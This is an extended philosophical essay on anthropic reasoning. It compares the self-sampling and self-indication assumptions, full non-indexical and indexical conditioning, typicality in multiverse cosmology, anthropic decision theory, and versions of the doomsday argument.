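Critics and defenders have argued about this case for more than twenty years. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, judged the arguments for SIA flawed or at best inconclusive. Ken Olum defended SIA as an answer to the doomsday argument. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, replied that Olum's defence fails and that people can reject SIA without accepting the doomsday argument.

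Adelstein accepts the philosopher's reasoning but thinks the philosopher is too confident. He says nobody should be certain enough of SIA to ignore the experiment. This is sensible advice, but it softens the conclusion by doubting SIA and doesn't show that SIA is reasonable.

He also argues that SSA makes people presumptuous. Suppose archaeologists find strong evidence of a prehistoric population of a quadrillion people who were just like us. If roughly 100 billion people have been born since, only about one person in 10,000 so far was born as late as we were. Someone using SSA would have to count this against the archaeologists' conclusion without examining any of the remains. Under SIA, the hypothesis of a larger population gains as much probability from its numbers as it loses from our late position.

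*The Unpresumptuous Philosopher* makes a similar point with an extreme version of Sleeping Beauty in which tails leads to a million wakings instead of two. If Beauty is a thirder, she must be almost certain of tails when she wakes, which seems presumptuous. If she is a halfer, she stays at 1/2 when she wakes but must become almost certain of heads on learning that this is the first waking. Both positions therefore involve extreme confidence at one stage and a drastic change of mind on learning that this is the first waking.

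That is a good reply to anyone who rejects SIA merely because it leads to extreme probabilities, but it helps less with the infinite case. Adelstein thinks SIA gives us strong reason to believe that every possible person exists, and he notes that some philosophers already hold views that might imply this, such as Lewis's theory that all possible worlds are real. But readers who think a trillion to one is too confident are unlikely to be reassured by a rule that also supports such a large claim.

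### Adam, Eve and the deer

SSA's most serious problems appear in thought experiments in which someone's plans for the future seem to influence the present. In Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Adam and Eve are the only people who have ever existed, and they know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Under SSA, their chance of being the first two people is less than one in a billion if Eve conceives, because more than 2 billion people will then have lived, and 100% if she doesn't. SSA therefore implies that even if the ordinary chance of conception is about 50%, Eve should conclude that her risk is less than one in a billion.

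In a second story, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve firmly resolve to have a child, using a method that cannot fail, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Suppose the ordinary chance of such a deer is one in 10,000. If no deer comes, Adam and Eve will be the first two of billions of people, and the chance of being that early is far smaller. With 2 billion people in that case, the odds favour the deer by about 100,000 to one, so Adam can wait for it instead of hunting.

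Bostrom also describes a version in which astronomers warn a future world government that a series of gamma-ray bursts will probably damage human settlements. The government resolves that, for each burst that occurs, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by an enormous factor. If it is certain to keep this promise, under SSA it can expect the bursts not to happen.

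Bostrom denies that this gives Adam magical powers. Adam's intention indicates that a deer will come but doesn't cause it to, just as a falling barometer indicates rain. Someone outside Adam's reference class who knew the same facts, except the fact of being Adam, would still put the chance at one in 10,000. Bostrom says that if Adam had really tried this, almost certainly no deer would have appeared. Adam would have been rational but wrong, because he was in a very unusual position and any method that relies on probability will mislead some people.

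Bostrom supports that last point by comparing Adam to a prisoner in a dungeon with 90 blue cells and 10 red ones. All the prisoners should be 90% confident that their cell is blue, although ten of them will be mistaken.

Adelstein replies that Adam's confidence was unreasonable before he looked for the deer, so the problem isn't that he turned out to be mistaken. It would likewise be unreasonable to expect heads because you feel lucky. Adelstein thinks our evidence can support claims about past events that would explain it, but an event's future consequences can't make it more likely.

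Ćirković has suggested that situations like Adam's are extremely unlikely to arise, so their strangeness matters less. In response, Adelstein describes a more modest case in which a device will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 is 47, and the world faces few other threats. If the population would otherwise grow to a million times its past total, users of SSA should be more than 99.99% confident that the number will be 47.

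Under SIA this doesn't happen, because the extra weight SIA gives to a large future population exactly cancels the improbability of being early in it. SIA can still override a known chance, but only for events in the past. If a fair coin has already determined whether one person or a million people exist, and you know nothing else, then under SIA you should be almost certain that there are a million. That is strange, but less strange than Adam's deer, since we often learn from present evidence that something improbable happened in the past.

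John Leslie is largely willing to accept what SSA implies in these stories, although he thinks Eve's case is different if the world is not deterministic. Bostrom finds the advice to Adam and Eve "deeply counterintuitive" and treats this as a reason to modify SSA.

### Sampling moments instead of lives

Bostrom's modified rule, the strong self-sampling assumption, applies SSA to observer-moments, so you reason as if your present moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. *Observation Selection Theory*, the chapter that develops the rule, gives the example of Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in one room and one hour in another, and he can't remember how long he has been anywhere. At any given time, he should be 2/3 confident that he is in the first room.

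In the rooms case, suppose everyone spends one hour in the dark and one hour with the lights on. Half of all moments belong to someone who knows they are in room 1 if the coin lands heads, compared with a quarter if it lands tails. With all moments in one reference class, learning that you are in room 1 therefore raises the probability of heads to 2/3, as it did under ordinary SSA.

Bostrom avoids this problem by letting the reference class depend on the observer-moment. People who can see their room number know something that people in the dark don't, so he allows the two kinds of moment to belong to different classes. People in the dark still assign heads a probability of 1/2. When a person sees the number 1, every moment in that person's class has the same evidence, whichever way the coin landed. The evidence therefore has a likelihood of 1 under both hypotheses, and the probability of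 heads stays at 1/2. Similarly, if Adam's class excludes the moments of people who know they were born much later, his early position no longer gives him reason to expect a deer.

This brings back the answer that seemed to conflict with ordinary conditioning. Adelstein objects to a similar proposal by David Builes because it lets people predict that they will become more confident. In the rooms case, a person in the dark gives tails 1/2. There is a 1/4 chance that they will find themselves in room 2 and become certain of tails. Otherwise they will stay at 1/2. Their expected confidence in tails after the lights come on is therefore 5/8, and it seems that they should already be that confident. Bostrom's defence is that the person has different self-locating information before and after the lights come on, so different reference classes may be reasonable at the two times. Whether this exception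 is acceptable depends on how strictly we think conditioning should apply to beliefs about our own position.

A reference class can also be too small. If it contained only moments exactly like your own, every theory on which at least one such moment exists would give your evidence a likelihood of 1. The measurement of 2.7 degrees would then be no evidence against the theory that predicts 3.1, and SSA could no longer explain how such measurements test theories, which was a main reason for accepting it. A suitable class has to be broad enough for cosmological measurements to count as evidence and narrow enough to avoid the conclusion about the deer. Bostrom accepts that the choice may always be partly subjective.

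### Why SSA depends on the reference class

Under SSA, the probability of heads can depend on the choice of reference class. Suppose that tails puts a rock, a person or a chimpanzee in room 2, and that you know you are in room 1. If it is a rock, heads has a probability of 1/2, because you could not have been the rock. If it is a person, heads has a probability of 2/3. If it is a chimpanzee, the probability depends on whether chimpanzees belong to your reference class. Bostrom lists Neanderthals, people who have never thought about such problems, and superintelligent computers as other unclear cases.

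Under SIA, the answer is 1/2 in every case. If the chimpanzee is in your class, tails gets double weight because it has two observers, but you have only a 1/2 chance of being the one in room 1. If the chimpanzee isn't in your class, neither adjustment applies. *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?* explains why this works in general. If a definition of "observer" doubles the number of observers on some hypothesis, that hypothesis gets twice the weight under SIA, but the weight is then halved because each observer is half as likely to be the one with your evidence.

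The cancellation occurs only if your reference class includes everyone who, for all you know, might be you, and the number of observers is finite. Under those conditions, SIA supports the view of Brewer and colleagues that any large enough class will do.

The two rules also give more similar answers when many other observers exist whichever hypothesis is true. Imagine that the world of the two rooms also contains a trillion people in your reference class who live elsewhere, however the coin lands. Before you see your room number, the chance that a random observer is in one of the rooms is almost exactly twice as high if the coin landed tails. Under SSA, learning that you are in one of the rooms therefore raises the probability of tails to almost 2/3, and learning that you are in room 1 brings it back to about 1/2, as under SIA. For the same reason, Adam could no longer expect his deer to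 appear if he and Eve shared the universe with a trillion other observers in their class. Bostrom avoids this in his stories by making the couple and their descendants the only people in the world.

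## What alternatives are there to these two assumptions?

Answers under SSA depend on the choice of reference class, and SIA makes people as confident as the presumptuous philosopher. Neal considers both rules makeshift and would replace them with the ordinary principle of using all our evidence. Some other writers keep a sampling step but justify it differently, some treat it as a hypothesis to test, and some don't assign probabilities in these cases.

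### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal calls his rule full non-indexical conditioning (FNC). Indexical words, such as "I", "here" and "now", have a reference that depends on who uses them. Under FNC, you condition on the fact that someone exists with exactly your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but not on the fact that you are that person. Most of these details are irrelevant to the question, and conditioning on an irrelevant fact leaves the probabilities unchanged.

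Neal uses a thought experiment to show why the details are needed. You are in an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, and every number is equally likely beforehand. Each subject sits alone, flips a coin three times and records the results. You get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that *somebody* recorded that sequence, having 20 subjects becomes about seven times as probable as having one. This can't be right, because you had to record some sequence, and which one you recorded is no evidence about the number of subjects.

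Now add your age, your hair colour, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding. Let ε be the tiny probability that a given subject fits this whole description and also records your sequence. With *n* subjects, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − ε)^n ≈ nε

so 20 subjects are 20 times as probable as one. Ordinary indexical reasoning leads to the same answer, since your chance of being recruited is proportional to the number of people recruited.

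The factor *n* appears whenever a hypothesis implies more places where a person like you could arise, such as rooms, planets or generations, because each place is another chance for your memories to occur. With the coin and two rooms, the probability that someone in the dark has your exact memories is ε if the coin landed heads and about 2ε if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Once you have seen the number 1, your memories include it, and only the person in room 1 could have them. There is then one chance on either outcome, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

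These answers match SIA's but don't require choosing a reference class. If tails puts a chimpanzee in room 2 instead of a person, we need only the probability that it has your memories, which is zero, and don't have to decide whether it is "one of us".

Neal's example of the sailor's child has the structure of Sleeping Beauty without the amnesia. A sailor knows two women in different ports who each want a child with him, and he tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with both. If it lands heads, he has one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child and don't know the order of the cities. Your birth was certain if the coin landed tails and had a probability of 1/2 if it landed heads, so the probability that you are his only child is 1/3. Your mother should agree, and Bostrom's point that you could never have observed your own absence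 doesn't apply to her, because she would have existed whether or not you were born.

SSA also gives 1/3 here if the reference class is everyone on Earth. The example therefore counts against narrow reference classes more than against SSA itself.

### When every memory occurs somewhere

FNC agrees with SIA only when your memories are unlikely to occur at all. For the two rooms in the dark, the exact probability of heads is 1/(3 − ε), which is 1/3 when ε is tiny, 0.4 when ε is 1/2, and 1/2 when ε is 1. When ε is 1, everyone the machine creates is certain to have identical experiences. With such perfect duplicates, FNC therefore gives heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after you see the number 1, and nobody can hold both answers without violating ordinary conditioning.

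Neal replies that perfect duplication is arguably impossible in principle. Even in Sleeping Beauty, the two wakings might differ in some small detail, such as a fly crawling up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. His reply seems fair for two wakings in a laboratory, but it is odd that the answer should depend on whether there was a fly.

In a large enough universe, duplicate observers are hard to avoid. Neal estimates that if each of a brain's roughly 100 billion neurons stores only one bit, there are about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. Even on very generous assumptions, the observable universe contains at most 10^42 observers over its whole history. The likelihood under FNC therefore grows in proportion to the number of observers until the universe is vastly larger than the part we can observe, and then levels off just below 1.

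Under FNC, unlike SIA, an infinite universe is therefore not certain. But this barely helps with the presumptuous philosopher problem, where the two theories imply 10^24 and 10^36 observers. Both numbers are far below the point at which the likelihood levels off, so someone using FNC also favours the larger universe by a trillion to one.

Neal defends this kind of preference when the theories disagree about how densely observers are spread through a universe of a given size. One of his examples is Marochnik's 1983 theory that Earth-like planets form only in a limited region of the galaxy, perhaps a tenth of it. Suppose a rival theory allows them everywhere and the two are otherwise equally plausible. Under FNC, someone who doesn't yet know where the Sun is should favour the rival by ten to one, because it allows ten times as many places for that person to arise. If the Sun is then found to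 be inside the region, the odds return to even, as they do when you learn that you are in room 1. Under SSA, the odds start even, and learning the Sun's position shifts them to ten to one in favour of Marochnik's theory. When the theories disagree about the size of the universe, as in Bostrom's original story, Neal thinks we can't draw a clear conclusion.

Once the likelihood levels off, FNC has a worse problem. If every possible set of memories almost certainly occurs somewhere on every theory, remembering the result of a measurement can't help you choose between theories. This problem was Bostrom's original reason for wanting SSA. Neal restricts his main argument to universes too small to contain duplicates and warns against trusting our reasoning about larger ones. He asks why, if everything happens somewhere, we should try to bring about a good outcome here.

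### Existing and being selected

Neal briefly considered adding the indexical part back. He supposed that everyone has a unique "essence" besides their memories and can condition on having it, but he saw no need for anything so mystical. Brewer and colleagues have since developed the idea in a preprint, without essences, as full indexical conditioning (FIC). Their reasoner, Alice, conditions on two things at once:

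P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists)

FNC uses only the first factor. The second is one divided by the number of observers in the reference class, as in SSA.

Brewer and colleagues compare FIC to running a huge simulation in which beings may or may not arise. If any do, the program picks one at random and returns its details as the data. FNC is instead like searching the whole output for a being that matches Alice and learning only that there was at least one. A larger population makes such a match more likely, but it doesn't make a randomly picked being more likely to match. Nobody has performed either procedure on us, so the choice between FNC and FIC depends on which procedure our situation resembles more closely.

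Tails doubles the probability that Alice exists and halves the probability that she is selected, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2 while she doesn't know which room she is in. It rises to 2/3 when she learns that she is in room 1, and SSA gives the same answer in both cases.

In the example of Wales and the United States, the two populations are W and U. Each Welsh person has a tiny chance ε of matching Alice in every detail, so the probability that she exists is Wε. If she exists, the probability that she is selected is 1/(W + U). The product is proportional to W/(W + U), the Welsh share of the combined population.

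This is why Alice was right to weight each possible Welsh share of the combined population in proportion to that share, which raised her probability that Wales is the larger country to 3/4. The size of the combined population no longer appears in the calculation, so being born in Wales gives her no evidence about it unless she already thought it was connected with the Welsh share.

If her reference class instead contained only herself, she would be certain to be selected. The second factor would then be 1, and the likelihood would be Wε, which grows without limit as the Welsh population grows. FIC would become FNC. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the class must be at least as large as the question, and claim that any class that large will lead to the same substantive conclusions.

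They argue for this by widening the class to the United Kingdom and North America. The likelihood is then the Welsh share of this larger population, which equals the United Kingdom's share of it multiplied by the Welsh share of the United Kingdom's population. If Alice's prior beliefs about those two shares are independent, she can use the evidence for each separately, and the wider class does not change her conclusion about the Welsh share of the United Kingdom's population.

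It does make a difference when the shares are not independent. Suppose Alice knows that Wales has 1 million people and thinks it equally likely that the United States has 1 million or 3 million. She also knows that 4 million people live in other countries and that there are 4 billion aliens.

| Reference class | Likelihood if the US has 1 million | Likelihood if it has 3 million | Posterior probability of 1 million |
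|---|---|---|---|
| Wales and the US | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.67 |
| All humans | 1/6 | 1/8 | 0.57 |
| Humans and aliens | 1/4,006 | 1/4,008 | 0.50 |

All three classes contain both countries, so each seems large enough for comparing the two. The answers differ because the size of the two countries relative to everyone else depends on which hypothesis is true. Neal found that the choice of class also changes the answer in Sleeping Beauty. He added a prince who wakes on both days however the coin lands. Under SSA, Beauty's probability of heads is 1/2 if her class contains only her own wakings, 2/5 if it also contains the prince's, and almost 1/3 if it contains everyone's.

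Brewer and colleagues' formula for dependent shares adds a correction for the other factors in the product. They say that dependence is the norm in applications of FIC, so by their own account the choice of class is not usually harmless. They give intuitive arguments in their preprint and leave the formal theory of reference classes to a future paper, which might specify the conditions more exactly. Until then, the safest choice appears to be the widest class, which avoids leaving out a population that matters. But this brings back the question of who counts as an observer, and where there are very many outsiders it moves FIC's answers towards those of FNC.

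### Do we have to assume that we are typical?

Some physicists reject the step of treating ourselves as randomly selected observers. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, compare a theory on which intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber us with a theory on which Jupiter is empty. If there are 7 billion humans and 700 billion Jovians, a randomly chosen intelligent being in the solar system has a 1 in 101 chance of being human. Under SSA, we would count our being human as evidence against the existence of Jovians without looking at Jupiter, which Hartle and Srednicki find absurd.

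They use "selection fallacy" for the mistake of treating us as if some process had picked us at random, when we have no evidence that one did. They add that they are both human, so if noticing this counted as a random draw, both of them noticing it would count as two, and the penalty would be squared to 1 in 10,201. The squaring isn't a serious problem for FIC, because Brewer and colleagues allow for people who meet usually coming from the same place and so not being independent draws. The objection that there was no draw at all is harder to settle, since equal probabilities can express ignorance without one.

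Hartle and Srednicki's alternative, which resembles FNC, takes the evidence to be that at least one instance of our data exists. They illustrate it with a universe that goes through cycles, each entirely red or entirely blue. Suppose there are 100 cycles, observers arise in half of them at random, and we see red. One theory says every cycle is red, and the other says only ten are. The probability that someone sees red is almost exactly 1 on the first theory and 0.999 on the second, so our observation hardly distinguishes between them, even though most observers would see blue if the second were true.

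Hartle and Srednicki accept this result, but their critics regard it as a disaster. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) argues that it would put an end to experimental science. With enough laboratories in the universe, someone will get any given result by chance, so building a second laboratory would make the results of both less conclusive. *Typicality Defended* (2007) makes the technical objection that, on the second theory, the probabilities that someone sees red and that someone sees blue are both close to 1, so they add up to almost 2. The likelihoods of all possible results of an observation should add up to 1, and when they do, the data favour theories on which we are typical.

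In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), Srednicki and Hartle answer much of this criticism. They grant that we can't distinguish between theories of a very large universe by whether our data exist somewhere in it. To predict what *we* will see, a theory needs a further assumption about which of the observers with our data we are likely to be. They call this assumption a xerographic distribution, after photocopying, and propose testing it together with the theory.

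In the model of red and blue cycles, if we assume that we are equally likely to be any observer, seeing red favours the all-red theory by ten to one. If we assume that we are equally likely to be any observer *who sees red*, then seeing red was certain on both theories and favours neither. Srednicki and Hartle see no reason to fix either assumption in advance, since any assumption could be wrong.

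In *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016), the philosopher of science Feraz Azhar summarises a test of this kind from his *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015). He again uses a universe of red and blue regions, and defines typicality as being a random member of the class of observers who see what we see. For any fixed theory, assuming typicality makes our data most probable. But a theory without that assumption can still make the data more probable than a different theory with it.

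The first result is unsurprising, because a class defined by our data is bound to fit the data well. The second is also limited. If typicality is best for every fixed theory, the combination of theory and assumption that makes our data most probable always includes typicality, unless we have a separate reason to reject that combination. Azhar's example is a theory on which Boltzmann brains, observers that form by chance with false memories, greatly outnumber ordinary observers. If we are typical of everyone with our data, we are probably Boltzmann brains, and our next experiments should produce disordered results unrelated to our past ones. If they don't, we can drop the assumption of typicality and keep the theory.

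Such tests may not always isolate the assumption. Azhar also considers simplified models that predict how many kinds of particle make up dark matter in roughly equal amounts. One predicts two or five kinds if we are typical and seven if we are not, so typicality makes a measurable difference. However, other combinations of theory and typicality assumption predict the same numbers, so a measurement alone couldn't tell us which combination was right.

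In *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, the cosmologists Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin (2007) defend a principle of mediocrity, under which we should assume we are typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence to the contrary. Ideally the class is everyone with exactly the same information. When its members perform an experiment, the class splits according to the results, and the probability of each result is the fraction of members who get it. In practice we know too little to use this class, so Garriga and Vilenkin use broader ones. They argue that the principle "simply improves the odds", because if everyone in a class bets on what most of its members will see, more will win than lose.

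This is a good argument for bets made within a single theory. If 90% of the observers in our class will measure a value in some range, 90% of them win by betting on it. It gives less support to comparisons between theories, because only one of the rival theories is true and there is no population of bettors spread across them all. Hartle and Srednicki's example is a comparison of that kind. Garriga and Vilenkin answer it by adopting SIA for the sake of argument, so that the theory with Jovians gains a factor of 101 for its larger population and loses the same factor when we find that we are human. This removes the absurdity, but it depends on SIA, which they describe as still somewhat controversial.

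Even the count of winners depends on which people are counted. Garriga and Vilenkin imagine equal numbers of large civilisations, with nine million citizens each, and small ones, with one million. Each civilisation has a single astronomer, and nobody knows the size of their own civilisation. An ordinary citizen should be 90% confident of living in a large civilisation, but an astronomer should be only 50% confident. They attribute the difference to the astronomer's knowledge that she is the astronomer.

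*Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) treats typicality assumptions as principles that guide inquiry. To learn anything from repeated measurements, scientists have to assume that the measurements are typical of what they are studying. They justify the assumption by using it successfully, though it could still turn out to be false. This account fits laboratory work well, because scientists who suspect that a sample is unusual can take another. We can't take another sample of our own position in history, so the assumption that we are typical of all observers who ever live has had no comparable test.

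### Choosing a policy instead of a probability

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) argues that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. He instead asks what people should do, using only what all sides accept: the ordinary chance of each outcome, what the people value, and the fact that identical people in identical situations will make the same choice.

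Take the machine that creates one person on heads and two on tails. It offers everyone it creates, in the dark, a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most they should pay? If the price is *x*, one person loses *x* after heads, and two people each gain 1 − *x* after tails. The expected total gain from a policy of buying is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − (3/2)x

which is positive if the price is below 2/3. Someone who cares about the average gain per person counts the result after tails only once:

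½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

The expected gain is positive if the price is below 1/2. The buyers' maximum prices match the probabilities that SIA and SSA give to tails, but both buyers assign tails a probability of 1/2 and differ only in what they value.

Selfish buyers can fall on either side, depending on what they mean by "self":

| What the buyer cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| The total gain of everyone created | 2/3 |
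| The average gain | 1/2 |
| Her own gain, counting nothing if someone else exists in her place after heads | 2/3 |
| Her own gain, counting whoever exists after heads as herself | 1/2 |

Armstrong supports these prices with a principle of consistency. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty can work out which purchases she wants her later selves to make and commit to them. The people in the rooms had no earlier time when they could do this, so he adds the principle that such background details don't matter if the choices, probabilities and payoffs are the same. For the selfish cases, he needs a further principle, that situations with the same possible joint choices and the same payoffs call for the same decision.

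Betting can't decide between SIA and SSA. A person who gives tails a probability of 2/3 and counts only her own ticket will pay up to 2/3 of a pound for it. So will a person who gives tails 1/2 but counts both tickets, because she reasons that her double will buy one too. Someone who both raises the probability and counts both tickets would pay up to 4/5 of a pound, and at a price of 75 pence this policy loses an average of 12.5 pence per toss. The price a person will pay therefore depends on her beliefs, her values and her view of linked decisions, so we can't infer her beliefs from the price alone. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether a suitable theory of self-locating belief, including beliefs about future actions, could lead a person who counts only what her own act causes to choose the policy that looked best in advance.

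The reference class also reappears as the group of people included when a buyer cares about the average. Suppose this group includes outsiders who exist however the coin lands. With no outsiders she pays up to 1/2, with one up to 4/7, and with a thousand almost 2/3. SSA's probability of tails rises in the same way as the reference class grows. Armstrong regards this dependence on who is included as a known difficulty with caring about averages. The problem is more natural here than in SSA, since we expect our decisions to depend on whom we care about but don't expect the probability of tails to.

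Armstrong's approach also makes the presumptuous philosopher less alarming. A philosopher who cares about everyone's total winnings might bet heavily on the larger universe without being almost certain that it is real, because a trillion times as many people will collect if it is.

The theory is less complete when people are not identical. Armstrong allows them to cooperate through "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how their decisions are related that come true if everyone involved holds them. But they may disagree about how to divide the gains, and the theory does not supply the agreed method of division that it needs.

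Armstrong's calculation also doesn't tell someone what to believe. A person who wants to know whether the coin landed tails, and has nothing to buy or sell, gets no answer beyond the original chance of 1/2. The calculation takes that chance as an input, and everyone agrees on it because the coin is fair. A decision that depends on how many people are still to be born needs a similar input, but the available estimates differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

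## Does our early place in history count against a large future population?

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our early place in history counts against a large future population, often by an enormous factor. If trillions of people will live after us, we are among the first few per cent of everyone who ever lives, and a randomly chosen person probably would not be. The doomsday argument concludes that fewer people are still to come than we would otherwise have thought. Its two best-known versions reach similar conclusions from different assumptions. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our early place does not change how many future people we should expect.

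### Carter and Leslie's version

Brandon Carter devised the doomsday argument in the early 1980s, and John Leslie has defended it at length. It starts from birth rank, a person's position in the order of all births. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, illustrates the argument with a simple example before arguing against it. About 60 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that the human race will either die out fairly soon, after 200 billion births in all, or last much longer and reach 200 trillion. If you are equally likely to have any birth rank, your chance of having your actual one is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 200 trillion in the second. Your birth rank is therefore 1,000 times as likely if the total is the smaller one.

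Bayes' rule combines this with the prior. Someone who began with a 1% probability for the smaller total ends at 91%, while someone who began at one in a million ends at 0.1%. The resulting probability of doom therefore depends on the prior, and a sufficiently optimistic prior keeps it low. The argument assumes SSA, a reference class that includes everyone still to be born, and no extra weight for hypotheses with more observers.

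### Gott's version

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar conclusion independently in 1993, without choosing a prior. If we observe something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of its lifetime. At the early end of that range, 2.5% of the lifetime has passed and the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the late end, the future is one thirty-ninth of the past. So, with 95% confidence,

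t_past / 39 < t_future < 39 × t_past

Our species is about 200,000 years old, which gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

The result changes if we count births instead of years. With 100 billion births so far, the interval for future births runs from 2.6 billion to 3.9 trillion. At 125 million births a year, those would take between 21 and 31,000 years. The two intervals differ because the population has grown, so a randomly chosen birth usually comes much later in history than a randomly chosen year. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, prefers birth rank for this reason.

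Gott's method also ignores everything else we know. The physicist Carlton Caves imagines arriving at a party for a woman's 50th birthday. By Gott's reasoning, she has a one in three chance of living to 150. We can reject this estimate because we know how long people live. We have no record of comparable cases for the human race, though we do know something about the dangers it faces.

Gott's version of the argument agrees with Carter and Leslie's if the prior probability of each total population is inversely proportional to its size. Lacki shows that, with this prior, the probability that the total exceeds N is roughly the number of births so far divided by N. After 100 billion births, the chance of a total above 10 trillion is 1%, as Gott's reasoning also gives. Gott's version in effect assumes this prior, so anyone with reasons for a different one should use Carter and Leslie's.

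### One real history out of a thousand

In the model of 1,000 histories, each history starts with 100 billion early people. Another 10 trillion follow if there is a singularity, and another 100 billion if there isn't. Suppose only one of these histories is real, the prior probability that it contains a singularity is 10%, and you know you live before the decision point. The table shows the weight of each possibility under the four rules, with populations in trillions and ε as the tiny probability that one of the early people has exactly your memories.

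| Rule | Weight of a singularity history | Weight of a quiet history | Probability of a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 0.1 × 1/101 = 0.00099 | 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 | 0.22% |
| SIA | 0.1 × 10.1 × 1/101 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.09 | 10% |
| FNC | 0.1 × ε | 0.9 × ε | 10% |
| FIC | 0.1 × ε / 10.1 = 0.0099ε | 0.9 × ε / 0.2 = 4.5ε | 0.22% |

The first two rows show the earlier results for SSA and SIA. Under SIA, someone who didn't yet know they were early would put the probability of a singularity at 85%, and learning that they are early would bring it back to 10%.

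FNC gives 10% for a different reason. Your memories include roughly when you live, so only an early person could have them, and both kinds of history have the same number of early people.

Brewer and colleagues also include everything Alice remembers, and they make her birth rank *k* part of the description of who she is. Her probability of existing is then ε if the total population N is at least *k*, and zero otherwise. Under FNC the calculation stops there, so a birth rank only rules out totals too small to contain it. Under FIC she must also be selected from the N people, so the likelihood is ε/N, which falls as N grows. FIC therefore agrees with SSA here, although it uses the same detailed evidence as FNC.

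### Few later observers, with or without a catastrophe

The probability fell to 0.22% because 10 trillion people live after the singularity, not because of the singularity itself. If nobody is born after it, either because it kills everyone or because the people alive at the time stop ageing and have no more children, then everyone in that history is early. Only half of the people in a quiet history are early, so under SSA the probability of a singularity rises from 10% to 18%.

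We can also divide the 10% prior equally between singularities with 10 trillion later people and singularities with none. Under SSA, the total probability of a singularity stays at about 10%, but the probability of one with 10 trillion later people drops from 5% to 0.1%. Nearly all of the 10% is then the probability of a singularity with no later people.

The name "doomsday argument" is therefore misleading, because extinction is only one way there could be few later observers. The demographers' scenario, in which the population dwindles and about 26 billion more people are born, would fit the evidence just as well as a war or plague that ended humanity after the same number of births.

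If people stop ageing, the answer also depends on whether we count lives or years of experience. Suppose that the 7 billion people alive at the singularity each live for another million years. If we count lives, the probability of a singularity is the 18% above. If we count years of experience, it falls to about 0.02%, more than 900 times smaller, for the same future. This is because only 0.04% of the experience in that history comes before the singularity, compared with a quarter in a quiet history where the average lifespan is 30 years before the decision point and 90 years after it.

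### When every history is real

Now suppose that all 1,000 histories are real and that we know 100 of them contain a singularity. Under SSA, you are equally likely to be any of the people who live before a decision point. Since 10% of them have a singularity ahead, your probability of having one ahead is also 10%. The shift has disappeared, although nothing about your own history has changed.

If every history is real, you know what the world contains but not where you are in it. Singularity histories contain most of the positions you could occupy, which exactly offsets the small proportion of those positions that are early. If only one history is real, you are instead uncertain about what the world contains. Under SSA, a large history that is merely possible gains nothing from its size, because it has no actual people in it.

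Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, explains the difference with a prison that has one cellblock of two cells and another of six. You are a prisoner in a cell numbered 2. Each block has one such cell, so the chance that you are in the small block is 1/2. Suppose instead that a warden picks a block at random, then a prisoner at random from that block, and the prisoner is in cell 2. The probability of this is 1/2 for the small block and 1/6 for the large one, so the chance that she picked the small block is 3/4. Garisto argues that doomsday shifts arise only when something first selects a world and then an observer within it. Assuming that only one history is real has the same effect as the warden's first choice.

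Olum thinks this difference counts against SSA. It means our chance of surviving depends on whether other populations exist, even in regions too far away to ever affect us. It might even depend on how we interpret quantum mechanics. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If such an event decides whether humanity survives, both the short and the long history are real, and the shift that arises under a single-outcome interpretation does not occur.

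A defender of SSA can reply that distant people may affect what we can infer from our position without affecting us physically. For example, Alice's birth in Wales is evidence about the relative size of Wales only because other people live elsewhere. This reply explains where the dependence comes from, but it is still hard to accept that learning about 999 unreachable histories should make a singularity in ours 45 times more likely.

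### When we don't know the proportions

Even if many histories are real, we don't know how many contain a singularity. Suppose all 1,000 are real and two theories are equally probable. Under the first, 1% of the histories have a singularity, and under the second, 19% do. The prior probability of a singularity is still 10%, the average of the two. Early people make up 33% of everyone under the first theory but only 5% under the second, so being early raises the probability of the first theory from 50% to 87%. The probability that a singularity lies ahead of us is then 0.87 × 1% + 0.13 × 19%, or about 3.3%.

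Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, reject the ordinary doomsday argument because they think the universe contains many civilisations. But they argue that our early position should still make us think that most civilisations are short-lived, a conclusion they call "universal doomsday". *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) accepts this conclusion but corrects the reasoning: our birth rank should change our confidence in rival theories about how common short-lived civilisations are, but it can't change the frequency that a given theory specifies.

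Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, work out how large the shift is. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that are long-lived, and let R be the number of people in a long-lived civilisation divided by the number in a short-lived one. If everyone in a short-lived civilisation counts as early, the likelihood of being early is

P(early | f) = 1 / (1 + f(R − 1))

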